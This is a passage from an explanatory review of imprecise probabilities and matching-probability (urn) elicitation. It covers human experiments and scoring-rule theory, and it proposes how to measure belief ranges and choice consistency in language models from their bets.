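People might also randomise to hedge, since a coin toss between the two shapes wins half the time whichever is larger. Halevy and colleagues separate hedging from incomparability with an argument about mixtures. Suppose a student reports 45% to 55% for both shapes. Offered a 55% lottery, she would let a coin decide between it and the left shape, and would do the same with the right shape. So she considers each of these coin tosses at least as good as the lottery alone. If she likes to hedge, she should also consider an even mixture of the two coin tosses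 at least as good. But this mixture gives her the lottery half the time and a random shape the other half, so her chance of winning is

0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.525

Nobody who wants the prize would consider a 52.5% chance as good as a 55% chance, so a preference for hedging cannot explain her answers as long as she considers each question separately.

When students randomised between the shapes, their choices fit indifference in 32% of rounds and a preference for hedging in 38%. The remaining 30% fit neither, and Halevy and colleagues attribute them to an inability to rank the bets. They consider 30% a lower bound, because someone who cannot rank two bets may still give answers that fit indifference or hedging.

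However, students had little incentive to avoid careless intervals. The intervals averaged about 27 percentage points wide. Under the payment rule, a student who had an exact probability in mind but reported an interval of that width around it would lose less than one percentage point of winning chance, or about 27 cents, and only if the computer chose that question for payment. Some intervals could therefore come from students who had a single probability in mind and did not bother to be exact. But students whose answers cannot be explained by common models with multiple probabilities spent longer adjusting their sliders (a median of 42.5 seconds, against 31.0 seconds), which does not suggest haste.

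The best evidence comes from two pairs of shapes with nearly identical areas. Students could compare the two squares by the length of one side, but had to consider two side lengths to compare the two rectangles.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Reported 50% for both shapes | 50% | 18% |
| Reported at least one interval | 32% | 54% |
| Median response time | 38.7 seconds | 48.4 seconds |

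Students were about equally good at finding the larger shape in the pair of squares and the pair of rectangles, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If the experiment had recorded only which shape they bet on, the two kinds of uncertainty would have looked the same. When students had more possible answers, they mostly treated the squares as a tie, while the rectangles more often left them with a range.

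The intervals are also a problem for the alpha rule. Under that rule, a coin toss between a bet and a lottery is worth the average of the two, so it is never better than both, and a person would report a single number for each shape. Abdellaoui and colleagues' method covers more general rules, but all of them assume that a person can rank every pair of bets. In Halevy and colleagues' data, the two upper bounds added up to 1.26 on average in rounds with an interval, whereas a broad class of cautious models requires a sum of at most 1. A simpler model, in which people have a range of probabilities and randomise whenever it does not settle the choice, did better. It predicts that the four bounds average 0.5, and in 51% of these rounds the average was between 0.49 and 0.51. However, people who had exact probabilities but reported intervals carelessly would produce the same average, and Halevy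 and colleagues say they did not design the experiment to test this model.

### What pairs of options cannot show

Even if an agent can answer "neither", its choices between two options may not reveal everything. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) shows this with an example like this one, in which the probability of an event ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. One option pays 1 if the event happens, another pays 1 if it does not, and a third pays 0.4 for certain.

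Neither the sure 0.4 nor the bet on the event is better throughout the range, because the sure payment is better if the event's probability is 0.3 and the bet is better if it is 0.7. The same holds for the sure payment and the bet against the event, with the two probabilities reversed. So neither comparison rules out the sure payment. But it is never the best of the three options, because at every probability one of the two bets is worth at least 0.5.

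Whether an agent would take the sure payment when all three options are available depends on its decision rule. A cautious agent would take it, because the worst case for either bet is 0.3. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, allows only options that are best under at least one distribution in the credal set. This rules out the sure payment. A third rule, maximality, rejects an option only if another single option is better under every distribution, and it allows all three. An observer who has only seen the agent take the sure payment over each bet separately cannot tell whether the agent would choose that payment from the full set.

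This difference disappears if the agent can toss a coin between options. A coin toss between the two bets is worth 0.5 whatever the event's probability, so it beats the sure 0.4 in a direct comparison. Schervish and colleagues use a theorem of Walley's to show that E-admissibility and maximality allow the same options whenever an agent can mix its options freely and its credal set is convex and includes its own boundary. Choices can then distinguish any two such sets. A convex set includes every mixture of the distributions in it, so the probabilities it contains for a single event have no gaps.

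Three-way choices can still reveal whether certain points on the boundary belong to the set, which pairwise comparisons cannot. For one event, they might distinguish a range that includes 0.3 from one that includes only numbers above it. This distinction matters for the theory, but a finite experiment with noisy answers could never settle it.

### Why it is hard to reward an honest range

Since choices take so many questions, it would be simpler to ask for a range and pay people according to how good it is. This works for a single probability. The Brier score charges a forecaster the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and reports r expects to lose

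0.6(1 − r)² + 0.4r²

which is smallest when r is 0.6. A score is strictly proper if the honest report is always the only best one, as it is here.

In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011; journal version 2012), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that a score for ranges cannot be strictly proper if it is a single number and changes continuously with the report. They give examples based on the Brier score. One penalizes the forecaster according to whichever end of the range is closer to the outcome. A report of 0 to 1 then never receives a penalty, so everyone should give it. Another adds the width of the range to the penalty. A report of 0.25 to 0.75 then receives a penalty of 9/16 whatever happens, while a report of exactly 0.5 receives 1/4, so even someone whose range is 0.25 to 0.75 should report 0.5.

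Other penalties have the same problem. A score that is strictly proper for exact forecasts cannot also make every range the strictly best report for someone who holds it. Any score gives each report two losses, one if the event happens and one if it does not. If some exact forecast has losses no higher than a range's in either case, nobody has a reason to prefer the range. If there is no such forecast, someone with an exact probability would do better by reporting the range instead.

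One solution, used by Seidenfeld and colleagues, is to replace the single score with two, one for each end of the range. The score for the lower end adds 1 to the loss if the event does not happen. A cautious forecaster's worst case is then the lowest probability in the range, so that is the best number to report. The score for the upper end adds 1 if the event does happen. Each score rewards honesty on its own, but their sum does not. Someone with a range of 0 to 1 loses 2 in total by reporting it and only 1.5 by reporting 0.5 for both ends. The forecaster must therefore prioritize one score and use the other only to break ties.

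An experimenter could pay for one of the two scores, chosen at random. A forecaster who considered each score separately, as the urn method also requires, would report honestly, but one who averaged them would have the same incentives as if paid for their sum.

Another option is to ask for more than one forecast. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) keeps an ordinary score such as the Brier score, but has the agent list every forecast it finds acceptable. If the agent follows E-admissibility, the list is exactly its set of probabilities, even if the set has gaps. For example, an agent might believe that one of two forecasters is right, where one says 0.2 and the other says 0.8. Its set then contains only those two values, and so does its list. If it followed maximality instead, it would list everything from 0.2 to 0.8, and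 the list would no longer show the gap.

A cautious agent would list only one forecast. With the Brier score, that forecast is 0.5 if the agent's range includes 0.5, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to 0.5. An agent with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 would therefore give the same answer as one that is certain the probability is 0.5. Even with the other rules, the method works only if the agent reports the whole list, since a single forecast from it would not reveal the width of the range.

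Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, respond to the impossibility result by adding the person who will use the forecast to the model. In their setup, a forecaster with a range cannot decide what to report because the range does not rank the possible reports. The user can help by announcing how they will turn a range into a decision and giving the forecaster a share of what the decision earns.

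If the user announces a fixed rule for acting on the report, the forecaster may have no reason to report its full range. For example, if the user always acts on the midpoint, a forecaster with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 does just as well by reporting 0.5. Singh and colleagues therefore have the user choose the rule at random after the report. The user might act on the low end, the high end or any weighted average of the two, and the forecaster knows only the odds of each. A report of 0.4 to 0.6 would still give the right decision at the midpoint but the wrong one for every other weighting, so only the honest range gives the right decision every time.

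This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because the score depends on a random draw as well as on the report and the outcome. The scheme also needs a forecaster who judges each report by the user's weights. If the user will act on the low end, the forecaster must evaluate that decision as if the low end were the true probability. A forecaster with its own attitude to ambiguity might not do so. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work, so we don't yet know whether the scheme would get a language model to report honest ranges.

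The philosopher Jim Joyce holds both that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that sets of probabilities represent them best. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that these claims cannot both be right. If they are right, the problem goes beyond the design of payments, since it would also be unclear what makes one range more accurate than another.

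### Separating beliefs from values

Every bet so far has had a single prize, so an observer did not need to know how much the agent valued it. Real decisions usually have more than two possible outcomes, and choices then depend on both the probability of each outcome and its utility (how much the agent values it). In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) studies what an observer can learn from such choices.

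Helzner assumes that an agent has exact probabilities and utilities but chooses noisily. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The agent's chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(s × expected utility), where s is what Helzner calls the agent's sensitivity. With two options, this is the formula for choice noise given earlier, with expected utilities in place of p and q. When s is zero, the agent picks at random, and as s grows, the agent comes closer to always picking the option with the highest expected utility.

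Choices between two options reveal the odds of picking one over the other, and the logarithm of these odds is

s × (expected utility of one option − expected utility of the other)

Setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1 fixes the scale. If the observer also knows the expected utilities, and they differ, this equation determines s. In practice the observer has to estimate the expected utilities too, but in Helzner's simulations the estimates of sensitivity were still reliable. The 90% interval contained the true value for 45 of 50 simulated agents, which is exactly 90%. The intervals were wider for highly sensitive agents.

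Beliefs and utilities are much harder to recover, because they affect choices only through their product. Suppose an option leads to a middling outcome with probability 0.6 and to the worst outcome otherwise. If the agent gives the middling outcome a utility of 0.5, the option's expected utility is 0.3. A probability of 0.5 and a utility of 0.6 would give the same result. Other options might distinguish these explanations, but in the simulations a change in beliefs could nearly always offset a change in utilities. The estimates of both remained imprecise at realistic sample sizes.

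One possible remedy is to add lotteries with stated odds, since choices between them depend on utilities but not on beliefs. Helzner proves that a sufficiently varied set of lotteries determines the utilities in principle, but estimating them precisely may take more data than a practical experiment can collect. When the total number of choices stayed the same, replacing some of the uncertain options with lotteries narrowed the intervals for utilities by less than 1%.

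A common statistical check did not reveal the problem. Helzner simulated 999 data sets and tested, one parameter at a time, whether the estimates of sensitivity, beliefs and utilities were well calibrated, and they all passed. The intervals for beliefs and utilities contained the true values as often as they should, but they were too wide to be of much use.

Bets with a single prize avoid this trade-off, because the utilities of winning and not winning are fixed at 1 and 0. If an agent with an exact probability chooses between such a bet and a series of lotteries, the chance of winning in the lottery it picks half the time gives its probability, and how steeply its choices change around that point gives its sensitivity. For an agent with a range of probabilities, different combinations of range width and ambiguity attitude can still produce the same choices.

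Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, to see whether sensitivity changed with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Each model decided which insurance claims to prioritise and chose between gambles on Ellsberg-style urns. Such a measure is useful for the insurance task because the task has no answer key, and experts might disagree about what the key should be, but an observer can still assess how closely a model's choices follow some consistent set of beliefs and values. The analysis supported an effect of temperature in two of the four combinations of model and task. Helzner treats the other two as inconclusive, since the data may not have been precise enough to show an effect. The results compare settings within one task and do not show which model is more rational overall.

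They also do not show whether either model had a probability range. Helzner's framework gives the agent exact probabilities, so the urn task could not test for ambiguity aversion. The framework also excludes theories such as Levi's, in which two options can be incomparable. If a model picked at random whenever its range did not favour either option, the analysis would show low sensitivity to expected utility and would not detect the range.

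## How can the method be run on a language model?

No published study appears to have used the urn method to recover a matching range from a language model. Researchers have tried several parts of the method separately, and their results show what an experimenter would need to change.

Models are easier to study than people in one respect. People may hedge across choices, but a model can't if it gets each question in a new conversation, because it has no record of the others. But researchers can't pay a model for its choices. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that some large surveys of people also use unpaid choices, and that a question about bets may prompt different thinking from a request for a number.

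### Writing the bets

For the flood example, the experimenter needs two bets on the event and two on an urn, all with the same prize.

| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Event | The river rises above 5 metres at the town gauge between 1 March and 31 May. |
| Bet on the event | You win $100 if the event happens. |
| Bet against the event | You win $100 if the event does not happen. |
| Urn | An urn holds 100 balls, each red or blue. At least 40 are red and at least 20 are blue. You have no information about the other 40. |
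| Bet on red | You win $100 if a ball drawn at random from the urn is red. |
| Bet on blue | You win $100 if a ball drawn at random from the urn is blue. |

Each question offers one bet about the river and one about the urn, and the model answers with the letter of the bet it chooses. The bet on the event is paired with a bet on red, and the bet against the event is paired with a bet on blue. To find an ordinary matching probability, the experimenter uses an urn with known contents, such as 45 red balls and 55 blue ones.

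The wording describes the event only once because a model's answer can depend on how a question is phrased. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) lists forecasts that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate conversations. The model put the chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 at 35%, and the chance that it would not at 88%, which adds up to 123%. It also gave 3% to "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but 10% to a death toll of "four figures". These are examples of violations, so they don't show how common the problem is. But if the same inconsistency appeared in bets, an observer would mistake it for a liking for ambiguity, which also makes the two matching probabilities add up to more than 1.

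An experimenter can test for such effects by putting the same choice into different stories. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* does this for single probabilities by rewriting one threshold as an insurance premium, a stake in a bet, the price of a contract and a sure payment. Those versions involve different amounts of money, so the model's answers could also depend on how much it values money. For the urn method, every version should keep the single $100 prize and change only the story.

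### Order, labels and repetition

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a game in which two players each pick one of two actions. In one version, neither action has an advantage. When the models reasoned before answering, all six picked the action listed first in the prompt at least 96% of the time in one of the game's two roles. Because Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts, the overall split was close to even, as it would be if the models had chosen at random.

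Labels also affect a model's choices. When Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered without reasoning, it picked an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. The colours of an urn could affect the result too. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that, in a task with coloured boxes, Gemini leaned strongly towards red boxes and DeepSeek leaned about as strongly away from them. The experimenter should therefore swap the order of the options, the letters, and the urn colour offered as the alternative to the bet on the event. The size of the prize seems to matter less. In Foster's game, multiplying the prizes by ten never changed a model's average share by more than 4.4 points.

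Every repetition needs a new conversation, because seeing earlier choices can affect a model's next one. Foster also asked models to choose between two letters with equal probability, and showed them their earlier choices. Five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin gives a different result from the previous toss only about half the time.

If a model answers immediately with a single letter, the experimenter can use token probabilities instead of repeated samples. If the output layer gives A a probability of 0.27 and B 0.63, the model would pick A in 0.27/0.90, or 30%, of the replies that contain one of the two letters. This doesn't work well for a model that reasons first, because the reasoning usually settles the answer before the model writes the letter. The letter's probability then reflects only one line of reasoning, so the experimenter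 still has to sample others.

### From picks to a matching probability

Suppose the model chooses between the flood bet and a lottery 20 times at each of several odds. It picks the lottery 6 times when the chance of winning is 40% and 14 times when it is 50%. The matching probability is where a straight line between these two points reaches 10 picks out of 20:

40% + 10 points × (10 − 6)/(14 − 6) = 45%

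If the picks are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way.

The number of lottery picks should rise with the lottery's odds, but chance can cause small reversals. If the model picked the lottery 8 times at 40% and 6 times at 50%, a monotone fit would replace both counts with their average, 7. Before using such a fit, the experimenter should check that chance could plausibly explain the reversal.

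The slope of the curve depends on the temperature setting, which has nothing to do with what the model knows about the river. For a model that answers with a single letter, the logarithm of the odds of picking the lottery is the difference between the two letters' logits divided by the temperature. In the example, it is about −0.85 at 40% and +0.85 at 50%. Halving the temperature doubles both numbers, so the model picks the lottery about 3 times in 20 at 40% and 17 times in 20 at 50%. The curve becomes much steeper but still crosses the halfway mark at 45%. The slope therefore measures choice noise, not the width of the model's probability range. Evidence of a range has to come from comparing bets on the event with bets against it.

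Some models produce almost no gradual rise. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched sharply from a sure payment to a gamble at about the point where their expected values were equal. A sharp switch makes interpolation less informative. If a model picks the lottery 0 times in 20 at 40% and 20 times in 20 at 50%, the formula gives 45% wherever the switch happens between those two values. For such a model, offering more lotteries and repeating each one less often works better. A sharp switch also doesn't imply an exact belief, since a cautious model with a wide range could switch just as sharply.

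### The search and its cost

The search for a matching range works as it does with people, except that many replies replace each single choice. With up to 12 stages, 2 choices per stage, 2 orders and 20 repetitions of each, one event takes up to

12 × 2 × 2 × 20 = 960 calls

The experimenter can vary the letters and colours within the 20 repetitions without adding calls. If token probabilities are available and the model doesn't reason first, 48 calls are enough, or 192 if every choice also appears with the letters and the colours swapped.

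The repetitions matter most when the model is close to indifferent. If it has a 60% chance of picking the urn bet, a single reply would send the search the wrong way 40% of the time. The majority of 40 replies would do so only about 10% of the time, if ties are broken by a coin flip. An early mistake is serious because the search never returns to urns it has ruled out.

People could correct such mistakes with the scrollbar before confirming their choices. A model could also adjust a range, but the result would then partly be a range the model stated. The experimenter can instead check the result with more choices. They keep the minimum number of blue balls fixed, vary the minimum number of red balls above and below the value the search found, and fit a curve to the model's picks. Then they do the same for blue. If both curves cross 50% at the values from the search, the urn matches the event.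 With five urns per curve, this takes another 400 calls.

### What the word "likely" is worth to a model

The closest existing work uses the first half of this method. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to choose between two chances to win $100, one with a stated probability and the other described in words such as "likely". The stated probability ranged from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points, and the models made each choice 256 times. Wang and colleagues then interpolated to find the probability at which a model picked each option half the time.

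The table shows the results for five of the 14 expressions, rounded to whole percentages. The human figures come from earlier research in which people assigned numbers to the same expressions.

| | Almost certain | Likely | Possible | Uncertain | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 42 | 36 | 35 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 58 | 52 | 48 | 38 |
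| Qwen2.5 7B | 83 | 5 | 5 | 36 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92 | 42 | 38 | 29 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98 | 65 | 55 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 98 | 50 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 46 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models largely agree on the order of the expressions, though not on their values. Clear exceptions include Qwen2.5 7B, which valued "uncertain" far above "likely". Figures below 5% are inexact because no lottery had odds that low, so they show only that the model took the 5% lottery more than half the time.

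Models seem to do better when researchers ask them for numbers directly. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), the models' average answers put 11 words in the same order as people's did, although the answer for "possible" was furthest from the human value. So a low value in a lottery choice doesn't necessarily mean that a model misunderstands the word.

Some features of the experiment could have affected the values. The prompt template always put the lottery first and labelled it K, so a preference for the first option or for that letter would have lowered every figure. The prompt also included up to 15 earlier decisions, which Foster's results suggest is risky. And the models either answered without reasoning or were told not to calculate expected values, so they might choose differently in normal use.

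An earlier set of expressions failed. With "It's undoubtedly to", Qwen2.5 7B's curve crossed the halfway mark several times, so it had no single matching probability. A monotone fit would have hidden these crossings. The same model also chose a lottery with a 15% chance of winning over a prize that it was "extremely certain" to win. Wang and colleagues suspect the awkward phrasing, among other causes, and switched to shorter expressions.

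Wang and colleagues also replaced the numbers in a standard set of gambles with words and estimated the models' attitudes to risk again. The models' basic risk preference mostly stayed similar, but their sensitivity to losses and weighting of probabilities changed more. This suggests that a probability inferred from one kind of choice may not predict choices of another kind. But some replacements were poor matches. For Qwen2.5 32B, "somewhat likely" replaced 10%, although the model's choices had implied a probability of 46% for that phrase.

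### What ambiguity aversion does to a matching probability

Another explanation for the low figures is that the models disliked vague odds. Under the alpha rule, an event's matching probability is

midpoint of the range − (α − 1/2) × width of the range

At the extreme, a fully cautious model would take a lottery with a 1% chance over a bet on a completely unknown urn.

A model might value "uncertain to win" at 4% because it treats the phrase as a 4% chance. It might also treat the phrase as any chance from 0% to 100% and give nearly all the weight to the low end. Bets against winning could help separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues didn't offer any. A rough substitute is to add the values of "likely" and "unlikely". The sum is below 100% for all seven models, ranging from 25% for Qwen2.5 7B to 96% for Mistral 7B, while the human figures add up to 105%. Ambiguity aversion would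 produce sums below 100%, but so would a preference for the option listed first, and the two words aren't exact opposites.

The urn choices in *Sparks of Rationality* are better evidence of ambiguity aversion, but they only indicate that α is above 1/2 for most of the models. A model with α = 0.6 and little choice noise would pick the known urn as consistently as one with α = 1. To measure α, the experimenter can have the model choose between the unknown urn and a lottery with known odds, then repeat the choice with lower and lower odds. The model switches to the unknown urn when the lottery's chance of winning falls to 1 − α, so a switch at 10% means α is 0.9.

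This also gives a way to estimate a range with fewer calls, since α and the event's two matching probabilities are enough to calculate it. The experimenter needs three choice curves, one for α and two for the event. With five lotteries per curve, this would take 600 calls. But the shortcut only works if the alpha rule holds exactly, which the full method doesn't require.

Both methods assume that a model has the same ambiguity attitude towards urns as towards floods. This is doubtful if the model has learned from textbooks that people avoid unknown urns. The experimenter could replace the urn with something less familiar, such as a warehouse with at least 40 crates of one kind and 20 of another, and see whether the matching probabilities change. They should also keep the rest of the prompt the same, because in *Sparks of Rationality*, a prompt that told Qwen3-4B to feel sad made it somewhat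 more averse to unknown odds.

### Picks that no single preference explains

An agent with a range might toss a coin when neither option is better, which would leave a recognisable band of mixed picks. Language models are poor at choosing randomly. When Foster told them to choose one letter with a given probability, such as 1/3, and another otherwise, most picked the more likely letter every time or nearly every time. They came close to the requested probabilities only when they could call a random number generator. With this tool, the average error for Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from 16.8 to 2.1 percentage points.

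A model that cannot rank two bets may just take the first one. Suppose it switches to the lottery when its chance of winning reaches 55% if the flood bet comes first, but 35% if the lottery comes first. If the experimenter pools the two orders, the model appears to pick each option half the time between 35% and 55%. Interpolation then gives an arbitrary point in that band, so it is better to plot each order separately. The model might have no preference within the band, or it might overvalue whichever option comes first by a fixed amount.

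An even split can also come from a mixture of preferences. A model might act as if the probability of a flood were 30% in half of its replies and 70% in the other half. Given a choice between a bet on the flood and a lottery with a 50% chance of winning, it would pick the lottery half the time. A smooth curve fitted to its picks would give a matching probability of 50%, which describes neither kind of reply. This model behaves as if it picked one probability at random from a credal set for each reply.

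Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found signs of such mixtures. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items in four tasks, using four prompt wordings, both orders of each pair and random labels. The models' preferences often formed cycles. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Independent noise around a single ranking could not explain the size of these inconsistencies, even when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately.

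A statistical model with several rankings often predicted the choices better than one with a single ranking. The effective number of rankings varied a lot between language models, even for a factual question. When they judged which of two US cities had more people, it was 1.0 for the two Gemma models and 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B. Chawla and colleagues note that comparing items on several criteria, or noise that is correlated between items, could also produce circular preferences, but they tested only the explanation based on a mixture of rankings.

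Another approach is to let the model decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. Forcing the models to choose would have turned all of these answers into apparent preferences.

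When Mahajan and colleagues left out the neutral answers to these abstract questions, the rankings agreed better with forced choices in specific dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive answers remained. For bets, the experimenter could run the forced choices first and offer a "neither" answer in a separate set of conversations. Models might choose "neither" less often for bets, which all pay the same prize, than for moral values.

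### Testing the method on bags of chips

Researchers should test the method on choices with a known right answer before using it on floods. Abdellaoui and colleagues excluded 31 people who failed a comprehension check, and models need one too. For example, a bet on red from an urn with at least 60 red balls out of 100 is better than a lottery with a 50% chance of winning the same prize. A model that often picks the lottery fails the check.

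The next test uses a bag with exactly 30 green chips out of 100, where the matching probabilities should be 30% for green and 70% against it. If the bag has at least 25 green and at least 25 yellow chips, the method should find a range of about 25% to 75%. These tests would show whether the search works, but not whether it can measure a range that the model has to work out for itself.

The experimenter can repeat the human bag experiment by putting the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws in the prompt. The draws are best given as totals, such as "25 of 100 draws were green", so that the prompts differ only in their numbers. Using each number of draws with either a quarter or half of them green makes six bags, and the searches would take up to 5,760 calls per model. The ranges should narrow as the number of draws grows, as they did for the students. They should also stay about the same at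 different temperatures, even though the slopes of the choice curves change.

If the ranges are equally wide for 4 and 100 draws, the model may be reacting to the statement that the bag's contents are unknown and ignoring the draws. If the two matching probabilities add up to 1 for every bag, the model may have exact probabilities or an α of 1/2, and the method cannot distinguish these. Ranges that narrow as expected could still come from a formula that the model learned from statistics textbooks. To check for this, the experimenter could give the model 4, 20 or 100 years of flood records for a river it has never encountered. If its ranges narrow for the bags but not for the river, the method works on textbook problems but may not be useful for forecasts.

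## Do language models choose as if they held a stable degree of belief?

A search for a matching range reduces hundreds of replies from separate conversations to two numbers, on the assumption that the same belief underlies every reply. If a model's choices depended mostly on how each bet was worded, the search would still return a range, but that range would not predict the model's other choices. Since 2025, researchers have tested in several ways whether models' answers are consistent with each other, mostly for single probabilities, and their results conflict.

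### Predicting a model's choices from its other answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether one number per case can explain a model's answers to many different questions. They used nine models: GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and three sizes of Gemma 3. Each model saw 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, it read a patient's profile from a US health survey and assessed whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, where most players try to identify the secret werewolves, and assessed whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and predicted whether the average outcome would be higher in one condition than in the other.

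For each case, the models answered 16 separate prompts. In three of them, they gave the likelihood of the event as a number, as one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as one of five probability intervals. In another, they made a decision without further instructions, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 prompts put the decision in one of these forms:

| Act if the probability is at least | Cost of missing a case, if a false alarm costs 1 | Bet: points won if the event is true, against 1 lost if it is false |
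|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |

An agent that maximises expected value would treat all three prompts in the same row alike. In the second row, for example, the bet wins four points or loses one, so it breaks even when the probability of winning is 1/5.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that all 16 answers depend on it. For a yes-or-no decision, their equation is

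logit(chance of acting) = k + b × logit(z)

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x), and k and b are constants that they estimated for each prompt. The constant b is positive and measures how sharply the decision responds to the belief. The model acts half the time when logit(z) equals −k/b. If b is 4 and k is 5.5, this happens at a belief of about 20%, and the model acts 89% of the time when z is 0.3 and 4% of the time when z is 0.1. Stated probabilities vary randomly around z, which fixes its scale.

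After estimating the constants on one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for new cases from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction ranks in the right order. Chance is 0.5, and for yes-or-no decisions concordance is the same as the AUROC. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for the weakest.

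High concordance is weak evidence on its own. Any model that responds to how ill a patient looks will tend both to state a higher probability and to recommend screening more often. Smolin and Wilder's harder test put the threshold from the prompt into the equation:

logit(chance of acting) = k + b × [logit(z) − logit(threshold)]

Here k and b are the same for instructed thresholds, error costs and bets. When Smolin and Wilder estimated them in two domains and predicted decisions in the third, the AUROC for the best models was still close to 1. The same number explained these models' decisions at different odds and in unrelated subjects, as a probability should, but the test doesn't check whether that probability is accurate.

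### Is one number enough?

Inferring z from 15 answers takes 15 calls, so Smolin and Wilder also checked how well a single stated probability could replace them. They compared the two by how far each raises concordance above 0.5. If all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the stated probability would have 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive power. The actual figure was over 90% for the best models and considerably lower for weak models.

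Smolin and Wilder also fitted a version with two hidden numbers per case, and its predictions were almost identical to those of the simpler one. The models may still have had probability ranges. The second number might have picked up any effect of a range's width on their choices, but the prompts gave little opportunity for such an effect to appear.

Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for each of two patients, but its range is 0.25 to 0.35 for the first and 0.1 to 0.5 for the second. If it follows the alpha rule with α = 0.8, a bet that the first patient has the disease is worth 0.27, and the same bet on the second is worth 0.18. Of the four bets in the table, only the one with a threshold of 20% separates the two patients, and choice noise could easily hide a difference in one answer. Bets *against* the disease would be worth 0.67 and 0.58. The matching probabilities would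 add up to 0.94 for the first patient and 0.76 for the second, which would make the difference in width much easier to see.

Smolin and Wilder's prompts contained no bets against the event and no partly specified urns. If every case had a range of similar width, the constants for the bets would have absorbed the effect of that width, so a second number would have added nothing. A model with an α of 1/2 would act on the midpoint of the range, however wide it was. The result is evidence against ranges that vary a lot between cases and strongly affect bets on the event, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of range.

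### Equivalent bets and different thresholds

Smolin and Wilder also used the constants to find the belief at which each model starts to act, and compared it with the threshold in the prompt. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the two were close in all three forms of the decision. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B followed the instructions less well. Weaker models in general had different thresholds for prompts that should have been equivalent, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an instruction or on error costs.

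Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain this, since declining the bet gives a certain payoff of zero. Caution about a probability range could also explain it. A fully cautious model with a range of 0.15 to 0.45 would decline the four-to-one bet, because at a probability of 0.15 the bet loses a quarter of a point on average. The same model might still recommend screening above a threshold of 20% if it compared the threshold with the middle of its range. Bets against the event would help here too, though a model that avoided all bets would also decline those. The urn method has an advantage because both of its options are bets with the same prize, so a general reluctance to bet shouldn't favour either.

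Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, directly tested whether models have a single switch point. Their prompts listed past observations, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and described a new case. The true probability of a positive outcome in the new case ranged from 2% to 98%. In separate prompts, the model stated its probability and made nine decisions, with penalties for errors that implied thresholds of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. A consistent model labels the new case positive at every threshold below its belief and at none above it. The table shows how often the nine decisions followed this pattern.

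| Model and reasoning setting | No features | 1 feature | 3 features | 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5, none | 85.3% | 82.0% | 90.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, on | 100% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 56.3% |
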